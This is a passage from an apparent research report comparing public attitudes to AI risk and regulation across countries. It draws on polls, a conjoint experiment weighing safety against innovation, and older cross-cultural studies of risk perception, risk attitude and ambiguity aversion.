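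Optimism about AI partly tracks trust in government. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Only 22 per cent of Greeks had that trust, while 44 per cent of Americans did and 47 per cent did not. In India, 89 per cent did, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. ISCA's *Attitude Toward AI Use* likewise describes Southeast Asian countries as both optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. But only 46 per cent of Indians had heard of AI, so their answer probably reflects confidence in the government more than any view of its AI policy.

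Republicans and Democrats live in the same economy, so comparing them is a rough test of whether trust in regulation explains concern about AI. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI. A year later, 49 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. The 18-point gap in trust went with only a 7-point gap in concern, so trust may matter but seems unlikely to explain much by itself.

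In *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025), Hubert Kiss and Alfonso Rosa-García compared average attitudes to AI in 47 countries, taken from an online survey of 48,340 adults, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less. A difference of five points on the index, such as that between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, went with about 0.67 points less acceptance, on a scale that they describe as running from 1 to 7. This fell to about 0.23 points after they adjusted for age, sex, education, national income and knowledge of AI. After the same adjustments, the link between democracy and trust in AI became too weak to distinguish from chance.

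The study also found that democracy scores accounted for 35 to 40 per cent of the gap in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies, before other adjustments. Democracy scores from 2017 gave much the same results, so AI's recent effects on politics cannot explain the link. The paper offers as a conjecture that people who are used to opaque decisions by officials may mind opaque decisions by machines less. Its fullest model uses eleven explanatory variables for 47 countries, and rich countries also tend to be democratic, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of wealth from those of democracy. Greater acceptance of AI also doesn't show whether people expect more benefit, see less danger or give danger less weight.

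Values provide a different kind of explanation. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed how 40,960 people in 24 national samples answered when asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer overall, and among the leading predictors in every sample. The paper then sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them.

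People's reasons for approving of AI also differed between countries. The religious and traditional countries had the highest average approval, although people there were not especially optimistic about science. In the secular countries that valued personal freedom more, approval depended more on optimism about science. No single scale from traditional to modern would predict both results. A reassuring scientific report might therefore persuade one public more than another, though Flanders and Nungsari did not test that.

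### Why the same answer can mean different things

Translation can change a question's meaning. In English, "concerned" can mean anything from mildly uneasy to alarmed, while the related French word "concerné" means that a matter affects you. The term "AI" can also be unclear. Participants in Gallup's trial interviews mostly thought of chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" for AI in general. An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup named specific tools, with different examples in each country. These examples make the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may be judging different products.

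Some publics may also be more inclined than others to agree with a pollster's statements, or to choose the strongest answer on offer. Indonesians agree with positive statements about AI more than almost anyone. They were also near the top of GlobeScan's list for calling AI's dangers very serious, and in a YouGov survey of 17 markets they were the most likely to call themselves cautious. The Japanese are low on both hope and fear. Indonesians may really have stronger feelings about AI than the Japanese do, or may just give stronger answers. Comparing each person's answer about AI with their answers about other matters could help show which. GlobeScan's question would allow this, because it covered AI as one of several possible global problems.

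Online samples miss people, especially in poor countries. S&P Global found that 68 per cent of India's internet users thought AI could replace their own job, but a survey of internet users can't represent a country where fewer than half of adults had heard of AI in 2025. Kiss and Rosa-García also used online panels, which they list among their study's weaknesses. Panels that anyone can join are even riskier. In one example from Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), 20 per cent of Americans under 30 in such a panel agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

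Interview methods can create a gap between rich and poor countries. In 2025 Pew mostly interviewed people by phone in rich countries and in person elsewhere, but used online panels in the United States and Australia, which were also two of the most worried countries in 2026. If people are more polite about AI to an interviewer in person than in an online survey, the survey method explains part of the difference between countries. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Canada and Brazil were almost as worried.

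Where criticising official policy is risky, people may hide their doubts about a technology that the government promotes. This could have lowered China's figure in GlobeScan's survey and explain some of the link between weak democracy and acceptance of AI. But the figure for young people in Italy was the same as for those in China, and the figure for young people in Japan was slightly lower, although neither Italy nor Japan has similar censorship. China's low figure therefore does not prove either that people there were afraid to speak or that they felt safe.

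Offering a middle answer can change a poll's result more than polling a different country does. Roser compared five American surveys that used random samples. Thirty-seven per cent of Pew's respondents chose the middle answer and 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent said more good. In Google's own survey, 33 per cent of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Both Google and Pew found Americans rather wary of AI, but comparing Google's American figure with Pew's Australian one could easily make them seem unusually keen.

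Repeating one question in one country avoids most of these problems. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, although Pew had slightly changed the introduction to the question. The share of American adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). We can be more confident that Americans have become more worried over time than that they worry more than people in another country, such as Brazil.

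### How much risk would worried people accept?

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the question didn't measure how large they think it is. One person might answer "very concerned" because they put the chance at one in ten, and another because they put it at one in 100,000 and think even that is far too high for the end of humanity.

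Two people who both tell a pollster they are concerned about AI might want opposite policies. One might accept the danger if AI promised to cure most cancers, while the other might refuse it for any benefit. Even if 73 per cent of people in each of two countries said they were concerned, one public might want to ban new models and the other to release them after a few more tests.

Polls that ask how concerned people are don't measure how much risk they would accept or what they would give up to reduce it. Also asking whether the government should do more for safety would not help much, because respondents can agree without making any trade-off. A choice experiment in seven countries did require respondents to give something up for more safety.

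## What people choose when AI safety has a price

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment on AI regulation. In December 2025, they showed pairs of imaginary proposals, whose features varied at random, to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants had to choose one proposal from each pair.

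Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would be either national or international. Every respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The two proposals in each pair were drawn at random from the eight possible combinations.

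Suppose one proposal offers national safety rules written by technology firms, and the other offers international innovation rules written by governments. Someone who wants safety but distrusts firms has to give up one preference, so their choice shows which matters more to them. A single choice could have many explanations, but the computer draws the features at random, so safety proposals are as likely as innovation proposals to be international or written by governments. If people pick safety proposals more often across thousands of pairs, safety must be the reason.

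Across the seven countries, respondents picked safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about three of every seven pairs. It implies that people chose safety about 61 per cent of the time when it competed directly with innovation.

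Safety mattered more than the other two features combined. Respondents preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each. On the study's estimates, national safety rules written by firms would win 53 per cent of their contests, compared with 47 per cent for international innovation rules written by governments.

### Support for regulation without much preference for safety

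Before the experiment, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The table shows their average ratings beside their choices. The last three columns give gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means people preferred the second option.

| | Support for regulating AI | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
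| China | 5.59 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Britain | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The Chinese and the British agreed almost equally strongly that AI needs regulation. When safety competed with innovation, the British chose safety about 69 per cent of the time and the Chinese about 51 per cent.

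The Chinese preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent. India's gap narrowly missed the same standard. Both gaps met it when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the survey weights, which correct mainly for the shortage of less educated people in online panels. The size of the Chinese preference matters more than whether it is exactly zero. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the true gap is unlikely to be more than 3 points.

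Chinese respondents cared much more about who writes the rules. They preferred governments to firms more strongly than respondents in any other country did, and they most favoured national rules written by the government, whether for safety or for innovation. A person can believe that AI needs regulation because the state should direct it, yet care little whether the state directs it towards safety.

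A tendency to give high ratings may also have raised the Chinese figure for regulation. When respondents rated each proposal separately, Chinese respondents rated all of them higher than other respondents did. A forced choice removes this problem because even people who rate everything highly have to reject one proposal.

Respondents who click at random pull every gap towards zero. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a check that required ticking two particular news sources. More than half of Indian respondents failed, which may have shrunk India's gap. But fewer people failed in China than in Britain, so carelessness can't explain why the two countries' gaps are so different. The overall results also hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg counted only people who passed.

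The Chinese may still give danger as much weight (b) as everyone else. In the formula V − b × R, their choices could instead reflect less perceived danger (a lower R) or more expected benefit (a higher V). People who saw AI as more of a risk chose safety more often, and the Chinese were the most likely to see it as an opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more value on growth driven by technology, which would mean a higher V.

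The experiment can't settle this because it used the words "safety" and "innovation" without specifying amounts of either. One respondent may have taken safety to mean fewer unfair dismissals, and another fewer deaths in war. Respondents weren't told how much innovation they would lose by choosing safety. A German who picked safety might have picked innovation if safety had meant delaying a cancer drug by ten years. The introductions to the three topics mentioned job losses, biased policing and arms races, but not the loss of control over AI or the other catastrophes that worry many signatories of joint statements.

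The results on international rules are easier to interpret. People in five countries preferred them to national rules. Americans had no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules, especially for warfare, even though international rules had the most support overall in that area. So the publics of the two countries that lead in AI were the two that did not prefer international rules.

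Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference on safety may come from nationality. Nearly half the Indian respondents and about a third of the Chinese counted as having high incomes, compared with one in eight Germans, so the elite group probably includes many people from the two countries that cared least about safety. If the difference is real, the officials who negotiate about AI may care less about safety than the people they represent, though well-paid professionals are only a rough stand-in for officials.

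### Seeing more danger but giving it less weight

In a much smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much weight people give to risk. They surveyed 52 people from Germany and 60 from China about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, such as flying airplanes, raising living standards or knowing a person's secrets. Each participant rated 15 of these for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100 and calculated how closely each scenario's average value followed its average risk and benefit.

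| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Average perceived benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Average overall value | −11.9 | 19.7 |
| Weight on risk | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Weight on benefit | 0.715 | 0.484 |

The Germans saw more risk than the Chinese but gave it less weight. An extra 10 points of perceived risk lowered a scenario's value by 3.4 points for the Germans and 4.6 for the Chinese. The Germans also responded more to benefit. Ten extra points of benefit made up for about 21 extra points of risk in Germany, but only about 10 in China. On these figures, the Germans needed about half as much benefit to accept the same added risk, so a poll that asked only how risky AI seemed would have wrongly suggested that they were more averse to risk.

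This is consistent with the larger experiment, in which Germans chose safety far more often than the Chinese did. For the average scenario, perceived risk multiplied by its weight is about 6 points in Germany (18.4 × 0.337) and less than 2 in China (3.5 × 0.463). Germans can therefore want more protection even though they give risk less weight, because they perceive much more of it.

Ratings of risk and benefit don't account for most of the difference in overall value between the two groups. If both groups had rated a scenario neutral on risk and benefit, the Germans would have valued it at about −10 and the Chinese at about +10. That 20-point difference is roughly two-thirds of the gap in average value. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain the difference, but they didn't measure it.

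The difference in weights may be due to chance. Brauner and colleagues describe the German and Chinese weights as significantly different, but their own standard errors don't support this. The two risk weights differ by about one standard error of the difference and the two benefit weights by about 1.8, while the usual threshold for significance is about 2. The samples are also far from representative. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and family. Only about a dozen people in each country rated each scenario. The study illustrates how perception and weight can point in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence that they do so in Germany and China.

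### Cleaning robots, cars and weapons

Other studies describe particular machines, so participants have less to imagine for themselves than with a word like "innovation". In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 316 people in Britain and 323 in the Arab states of the Gulf in late 2023. Participants judged a cleaning robot, whose mistakes would do little harm, and a smart car, whose mistakes could be serious. Each machine had one version that needed human guidance and another that worked largely alone.

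For the cleaning robot, ethical concern closely followed perceived risk in both groups, and expected benefits made little difference. For the car, people in both groups who expected more benefit were less concerned, and this effect was about twice as strong among the British. Rahman and colleagues call the cultural differences modest, and they avoid comparing the two groups' ratings directly because people in different cultures may use rating scales differently.

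With that caution in mind, the average ratings suggest that which group was more worried depended on the technology. On a scale from 1 to 6, the British participants were less concerned than the Gulf participants about the risks of the human-guided robot (2.6 against 3.4) but more concerned about those of the self-driving car (5.2 against 4.3). A survey about household robots and one about cars could therefore have ranked the two publics in opposite orders. However, the researchers measured ethical concern and didn't ask whether participants would ban the car.

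Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from studying satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, much as in the civilian survey by Bautista and colleagues. Respondents in every country gave the least support to fully autonomous lethal force, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

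Differences in outlook accounted for about half of the variation between countries. In some countries, for example, more people favour a strong military or expect AI to benefit society. People who expected more benefit from AI were much more willing to accept its military uses. People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more willing, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people fear AI because they think it is powerful, and for the same reason don't want their army to be without it when rivals have it. Others may regard AI as important for both good and ill. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. If the first is, more frightening evidence about AI could make some people more eager to build it, because they think going without it is dangerous too.

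### Asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept

We found no multi-country study of what probability of an AI catastrophe people would accept, though some studies come close. In the questionnaire included in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents use a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction in the next decade or two, then say whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or stop. But they don't say how low that probability would have to be for them to let progress continue.

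In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) studied acceptable risk by asking 488 Germans how they weighed the risks and benefits of using AI for legal advice and for settling legal disputes. The survey was limited to one country and did not cover catastrophic risks.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines in theoretical terms how large a chance of catastrophe a well-meaning planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or causes a comparable catastrophe.) The answer depends on how the planner values growth and survival, and a survey could show whether those values differ between countries.

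Estimates of danger can't replace such a survey. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, since voters who rank AI third, or who doubt that politicians can do anything about it, may still care. But the poll shows that voters can think the danger is high without making it a political priority.

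A better study could be a conjoint experiment that uses numbers instead of labels. Each respondent would choose between two policies for releasing advanced AI, or reject both and keep today's systems. The policies would differ in the chance of a disaster that kills a million people within ten years, say 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. They would also differ in benefits, such as a rise in household income or the earlier arrival of a cancer treatment. The rise in income would be easier to compare across rich and poor countries as a percentage than in dollars.

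Researchers could then calculate how much extra income people would need to accept a given risk. Suppose that in one country an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster makes people 4 points less likely to choose a policy, and each extra 1 per cent of income makes them 2 points more likely to choose it. They would need 2 per cent more income to accept the extra risk. In a second country the effect of risk is the same, but each 1 per cent of income adds only 1 point, so people would need 4 per cent. If these rates stayed constant, people would accept a policy that raised incomes by 10 per cent up to an extra risk of 5 in 1,000 in the first country and 2.5 in 1,000 in the second.

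People find small probabilities hard to judge, so the survey would have to check that they were responding to the numbers. Some pairs could include a policy that is worse than the other in every respect, which nobody who understood the question should choose. Researchers could also make the risks ten times larger or smaller for some respondents. If the answers stayed the same, people were probably reacting to the word "disaster" rather than the probability.

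Respondents may also disbelieve the numbers, so a high R could be mistaken for a high b. The researchers should ask respondents how risky each policy seems and what they believe the chance actually is, as well as which policy they prefer.

Two further comparisons would show what kind of risk people mind. The first would measure catastrophe aversion by comparing two policies with the same expected number of deaths, which would come all at once under one policy and be scattered over many years under the other. The second would measure dislike of ambiguity by comparing a policy with a known risk of 1 in 1,000 to one whose risk experts could only place somewhere between zero and 2 in 1,000.

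The researchers would need random samples and the same interview method in every country, and ideally a separate sample of officials. They should also ask people to make the same choices about a familiar hazard, such as a chemical plant. If people in a country are equally strict about both, their caution probably has little to do with AI.

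## What experiments and hazard ratings show about risk attitudes across cultures

Psychologists and economists were comparing how people in different countries handle risks to their money and safety long before anyone polled the public about AI. Their studies may show whether a country is strict about AI only because it is strict about risk in general. This section starts with Weber and Hsee's experiment because it measured risk perception and risk attitude separately.

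The study included 86 students in the United States, 85 in China, 81 in Poland and only 31 in Germany, because of a misunderstanding about numbers. The students imagined having $20,000 to invest. For each of 12 investments with exact odds, they stated the highest price they would pay and rated the risk from 0 to 100. One investment offered an 11 per cent chance of gaining $9,300, a 44 per cent chance of gaining $3,400 and a 45 per cent chance of losing $2,400. Another had almost the same average payoff but carried a 6 per cent chance of losing $8,100. Students in all four countries rated the second investment as riskier and offered less for it.

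The average investment was worth $682. Chinese students offered $487 on average, Poles $352 and Americans $320, with the Germans close to the Americans. These prices alone suggest that the Chinese minded risk least. Weber and Hsee also calculated how each student's prices changed with their own risk ratings. The result is the weight on risk in the table, which corresponds to −b in the formula, so a more negative number means a stronger dislike of risk.

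| | Average risk rating | Students who paid less for what they thought riskier | Average weight on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.2 | 76% | −1.59 |
| Germany | 47.4 | 71% | −1.18 |
| Poland | 46.8 | 70% | −1.22 |
| China | 41.9 | 67% | −0.66 |

Chinese students saw the least risk in the investments, and most students in every country disliked the risk they saw. Weber and Hsee concluded that the Chinese students paid more because the investments looked safer to them, and that attitudes to perceived risk were much the same across the countries studied.

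### The cushion hypothesis

Weber and Hsee proposed the cushion hypothesis to explain why identical odds looked safer to Chinese students. They argue that in a collectivist society, where people are closely tied to their families and other groups, relatives will help someone who loses a lot of money. If an investor stands to lose $8,000 and relatives would cover half, the investor's own loss is $4,000, so a low risk rating is accurate.

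The main rival explanation is the opportunity hypothesis. Chicago Booth, the business school where Hsee worked, quotes him comparing China's fast-growing economy to America in the Gold Rush, when many people gained from taking great risks. People who have seen risk-taking succeed may mind risk less, which would lower b, whereas a family cushion would lower R.

Polish students' prices were much closer to the Americans' than to the Chinese students', and they gave risk almost the same weight as the Germans did. This contradicts the opportunity hypothesis, which predicts that they would resemble the Chinese students because Poland was also leaving central planning behind. The results fit the cushion hypothesis better. It predicts that people in more collectivist countries perceive less risk, and the average ratings fell in the predicted order, from the United States to Germany, Poland and China.

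Four countries are a weak test, though. l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) point out in *All over the map* that national income would also fit the results. Ranking the four countries from richest to poorest gives the same order. Weber and Hsee also inferred the cushion from nationality and didn't measure how much help each student could expect.

An earlier experiment fits the hypothesis poorly. Bontempo, Bottom and Weber (1997) asked students in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, as well as Taiwanese security analysts, to rate the risk of lotteries. The size of the possible loss affected ratings more in Hong Kong and Taiwan than in the two Western countries. If families there cushioned large losses, one would expect the size of the loss to matter less.

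Hsee and Weber's 1999 paper, *Cross-national Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, gives more support to the cushion explanation. It found that Chinese students were more willing than American students to take risks with investments, but not in medical or academic decisions. This makes sense if the cushion is money, since relatives can repay a debt but can't sit an exam or undergo an operation for someone else. It also means that willingness to take risks in one kind of decision is a poor guide to willingness in another.

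### Were the attitudes really the same?

Weber and Hsee have good evidence that perceptions of risk differed, but much weaker evidence that attitudes toward it were alike. Counting how many people dislike risk doesn't show how strongly they dislike it. In the earlier example of two countries with b = 2 and b = 3, everyone would count as averse to risk, yet the countries made opposite decisions about the same model.

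The weights measure strength, and the American weight was 2.4 times the Chinese one. The average American risk rating was only about 25 per cent higher than the Chinese average. If these averages were exact, attitude would have separated the two groups more than perception did.

The averages are also too uncertain to show that attitudes were equal. The differences between the four countries' weights on risk (p < 0.10) fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A second measure, which compared each student's weight on risk with the weight on average payoff, found no significant difference. The results are therefore compatible with equal attitudes, but also with Americans giving risk twice as much weight as the Chinese. To establish equality, Weber and Hsee would have needed enough students to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Their sample included 31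 Germans, so it provides very little evidence about Germany.

In the small AI survey by Brauner and colleagues, by contrast, Chinese participants gave risk slightly more weight than German participants did, though this difference may also be due to chance. It is not yet known whether Chinese people have a higher or lower b than Westerners.

### Bolder gamblers in poorer countries

Later researchers covered many more countries, but most no longer asked participants how risky each gamble seemed. Their results show how willing people are to take risks, which depends on both how risky a gamble seems to them and their attitude toward risk.

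L'Haridon and Vieider ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. In one task, students chose between a one-in-eight chance of winning €20 and a sure sum that rose in steps from nothing to €20. The sum at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure money showed how much the gamble was worth to them. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each student's choices at random and carried it out with real money. They adjusted the amounts for local prices, and a student could expect to earn about €18 in an hour.

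In every country, students were more willing to gamble on a small chance of winning than on a large one. Students in poorer countries were on average more willing to take risks overall. German, Australian and American students gave a possible win the least weight, while Ethiopian, Peruvian, Nicaraguan and Nigerian students gave it the most. Chinese students gave it only slightly more weight than American students did.

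Vieider and other colleagues gave similar tasks to a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, whose attitudes resembled those of the Ethiopian students and who were also bolder than the Western students. Students in poor countries may come from unusually rich families, so this broader sample makes it less likely that the earlier result was an accident of sampling. The link with national income also remained when l'Haridon and Vieider adjusted for geography, legal traditions and the quality of institutions.

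L'Haridon and Vieider used answers about one gamble, which offered an even chance of a gain or a loss, to estimate how much more a loss mattered to students than a gain of the same size. This loss aversion was stronger in poorer countries. Releasing an AI model can also bring both gains and losses, so the finding that students in poorer countries were bolder may not apply to it.

Researchers disagree about the role of cultural values in risk attitudes. In the 1970s the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede began scoring countries on scales such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance, roughly a dislike of unclear situations. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, surveyed people in 53 countries about imaginary lotteries. In every country people were on average cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses. How cautious they were depended on economic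 conditions and on both of these scales. L'Haridon and Vieider put Hofstede's questions to their own students and found that the answers explained almost nothing. They also criticise the survey for asking how much people would pay for a gamble over gains, but how much they would have to be paid to accept a gamble over losses. This difference between the questions can itself make the answers differ.

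The largest study, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), used nationally representative samples rather than students. Its Global Preference Survey questioned 80,000 people in 2012, in 76 countries that contain about 90 per cent of the world's population. Each person made five choices between an imaginary gamble and a sure sum, and rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Falk and colleagues had chosen these questions because the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

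All ten of the most risk-tolerant countries were in Africa or the Middle East. People in Western Europe, China, Japan and South Korea were fairly cautious. The Chinese result fits poorly with Weber and Hsee's finding that Chinese students were bold about investments. Both results could be right, because the studies took place at least 14 years apart, and one had students price investments while the other had average citizens describe their general taste for risk. Together, they don't support a simple statement that the Chinese are bold or cautious.

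The survey gives the cushion hypothesis mixed support. Countries' willingness to take risks was unrelated to their individualism (correlation −0.01), but it rose with the strength of family ties (0.34). Family ties are more directly relevant to the hypothesis, since they determine who will help after a loss. However, countries with strong and weak family ties also differ in many other ways, including income.

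In *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compared the worldwide data sets and found broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between methods of measurement. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog post about their review, notes that, puzzlingly, richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, while people in richer countries are often less willing. The pattern within countries therefore doesn't show that people will become more willing to take risks as their country grows richer.

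### When nobody knows the odds

The same 30-country experiment also tested ambiguity, which is closer to the situation with AI. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) offered students gambles on two urns of eight balls each. The first urn contained the numbers 1 to 8 once each. In the second, some numbers could be missing and others repeated. A student who bet on a 1 or a 2 had a two-in-eight chance with the first urn and an unknown chance with the second.

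Students' ambiguity aversion was measured by how much more they valued a bet with known odds than one with unknown odds. Students in all 30 countries were averse to ambiguity when they could win money. Belgian students, for example, would on average have given up 10 percentage points of their chance of winning to know the odds. Students in richer countries disliked ambiguity more.

Aversion to unknown odds was much weaker overall for losses. The average student in Britain, Peru and Tunisia may have been indifferent, and Nigerian students preferred the unknown odds. But across the whole sample, aversion was strongest when the probability of loss was small. Many experts think an AI disaster is unlikely, so this part of the experiment is probably the most relevant to AI. It suggests that people in many countries would dislike not knowing the odds of a disaster.

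### How much nationality explains

Researchers can divide the variation in people's answers into differences between countries' averages and differences among people in the same country. The table gives the share that comes from differences between countries' averages.

| Study | What it measured | Share between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | Willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| l'Haridon and Vieider | Pessimism about gains | 13.3% |
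| l'Haridon and Vieider | Optimism about losses | 6.4% |
| l'Haridon and Vieider | Response to changes in probability | Over 30% |
| l'Haridon and colleagues | Ambiguity aversion | 0.8% |

Nationality accounted for as much as a third of the differences between people only in how they responded to changing probabilities. It accounted for about a tenth of the differences in general boldness. In the Global Preference Survey, sub-Saharan Africans averaged 0.34 for boldness and western Europeans −0.11, on a scale where roughly two-thirds of the world's people fall between −1 and +1. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen western European would be bolder than a randomly chosen sub-Saharan African about 37 per cent of the time.

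These shares are somewhat too low, because people answer inconsistently and this adds to the measured variation within countries. When people answer a question of this kind twice, their two answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this would raise the 9 per cent figure to between 15 and 18 per cent, which still leaves most of the variation within countries.

Inconsistent answers are a much bigger problem in tasks about ambiguity. When l'Haridon and colleagues gave students two almost identical tasks, the correlation between the answers was only 0.24 for a small chance of winning and 0.53 for a large one. Of all pairs of countries, 88 per cent differed significantly in their aversion to ambiguous gains, so the share of 0.8 per cent reflects noise in the answers and isn't evidence that countries are alike.

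In the surveys about AI by Bautista and Jungherr and their colleagues, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's views. Knowing a person's nationality therefore does little to help predict their view. We can't infer from this how far apart two governments will be, because a government may follow its average voter, and a modest gap between averages can change which policy wins.

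### Dread and the unknown

Gambles leave out much of what people dislike about dangerous technologies. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident records that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, for the same benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues thought accident records were a poor guide to what people wanted, so in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they asked people directly.

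Their participants, mostly members of a civic group in Oregon, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and said how much safer each ought to be. They also rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. This approach became known as the psychometric method.

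The researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for characteristics that tend to go together. If hazards that people can't control usually could also kill thousands, the two ratings can be merged into one dimension. *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic's review of this work, describes two main dimensions, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on the unknown if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored very high on dread and bicycles very low. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

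Researchers repeated the exercise in Hungary, Norway, Hong Kong and Japan, among other places, and usually found similar dimensions. But people in different countries sometimes differed in where they placed particular hazards on those dimensions and in how much risk they saw overall. Hungarian students in the 1980s rated nearly all hazards as less risky than American students did. Relative to other hazards, the Hungarians worried more about everyday dangers and the Americans more about new technologies. So people in different countries seem to find similar features frightening but disagree about which technologies have them.

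Most of these studies used small groups of students or volunteers, so their national averages are not reliable. Averaging also makes the method seem to explain more than it does. Dread can explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles without explaining much about why one neighbour fears nuclear power and another doesn't. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg estimated that the usual characteristics, such as dread, account for only about 20 per cent of the variation in perceived risk among individuals.

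Frontier AI would probably score high on both dimensions because it is new, its makers don't fully understand it, and many people feel they have no control over it. Its ratings could still vary between countries. People who think of AI as a homework helper may rate it close to bicycles, while people who think of autonomous weapons may rate it close to nuclear power. Dread also combines reasons that a policymaker needs to separate. A person may dread AI because they think disaster is likely, because it could kill many people at once, or because a foreign company would impose the risk on them. Countries' accident limits are better evidence of how much the number of deaths in a single event matters.

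### Worldviews inside a country

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a different reason why neighbours fear different things. They argued that people pay attention to dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. A person who distrusts big business, for example, will readily believe that its products are poisonous. By "culture" they meant a shared outlook of this kind, so neighbours can belong to different cultures.

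Their approach, which came to be called cultural theory, sorts outlooks by how strongly people belong to a group and how far rules and ranks restrict what they do. Hierarchists favour strong groups with clear ranks and tend to trust official experts. Egalitarians want strong groups without ranks and distrust technologies that give a few people power. Individualists want neither strong groups nor ranks, and fear regulation more than most hazards. Fatalists feel bound by rules without belonging to a group, and see little point in worrying about dangers they can't control. For AI, the theory might predict that egalitarians will fear a few companies growing too powerful, while hierarchists will fear criminals using models that no authority has licensed.

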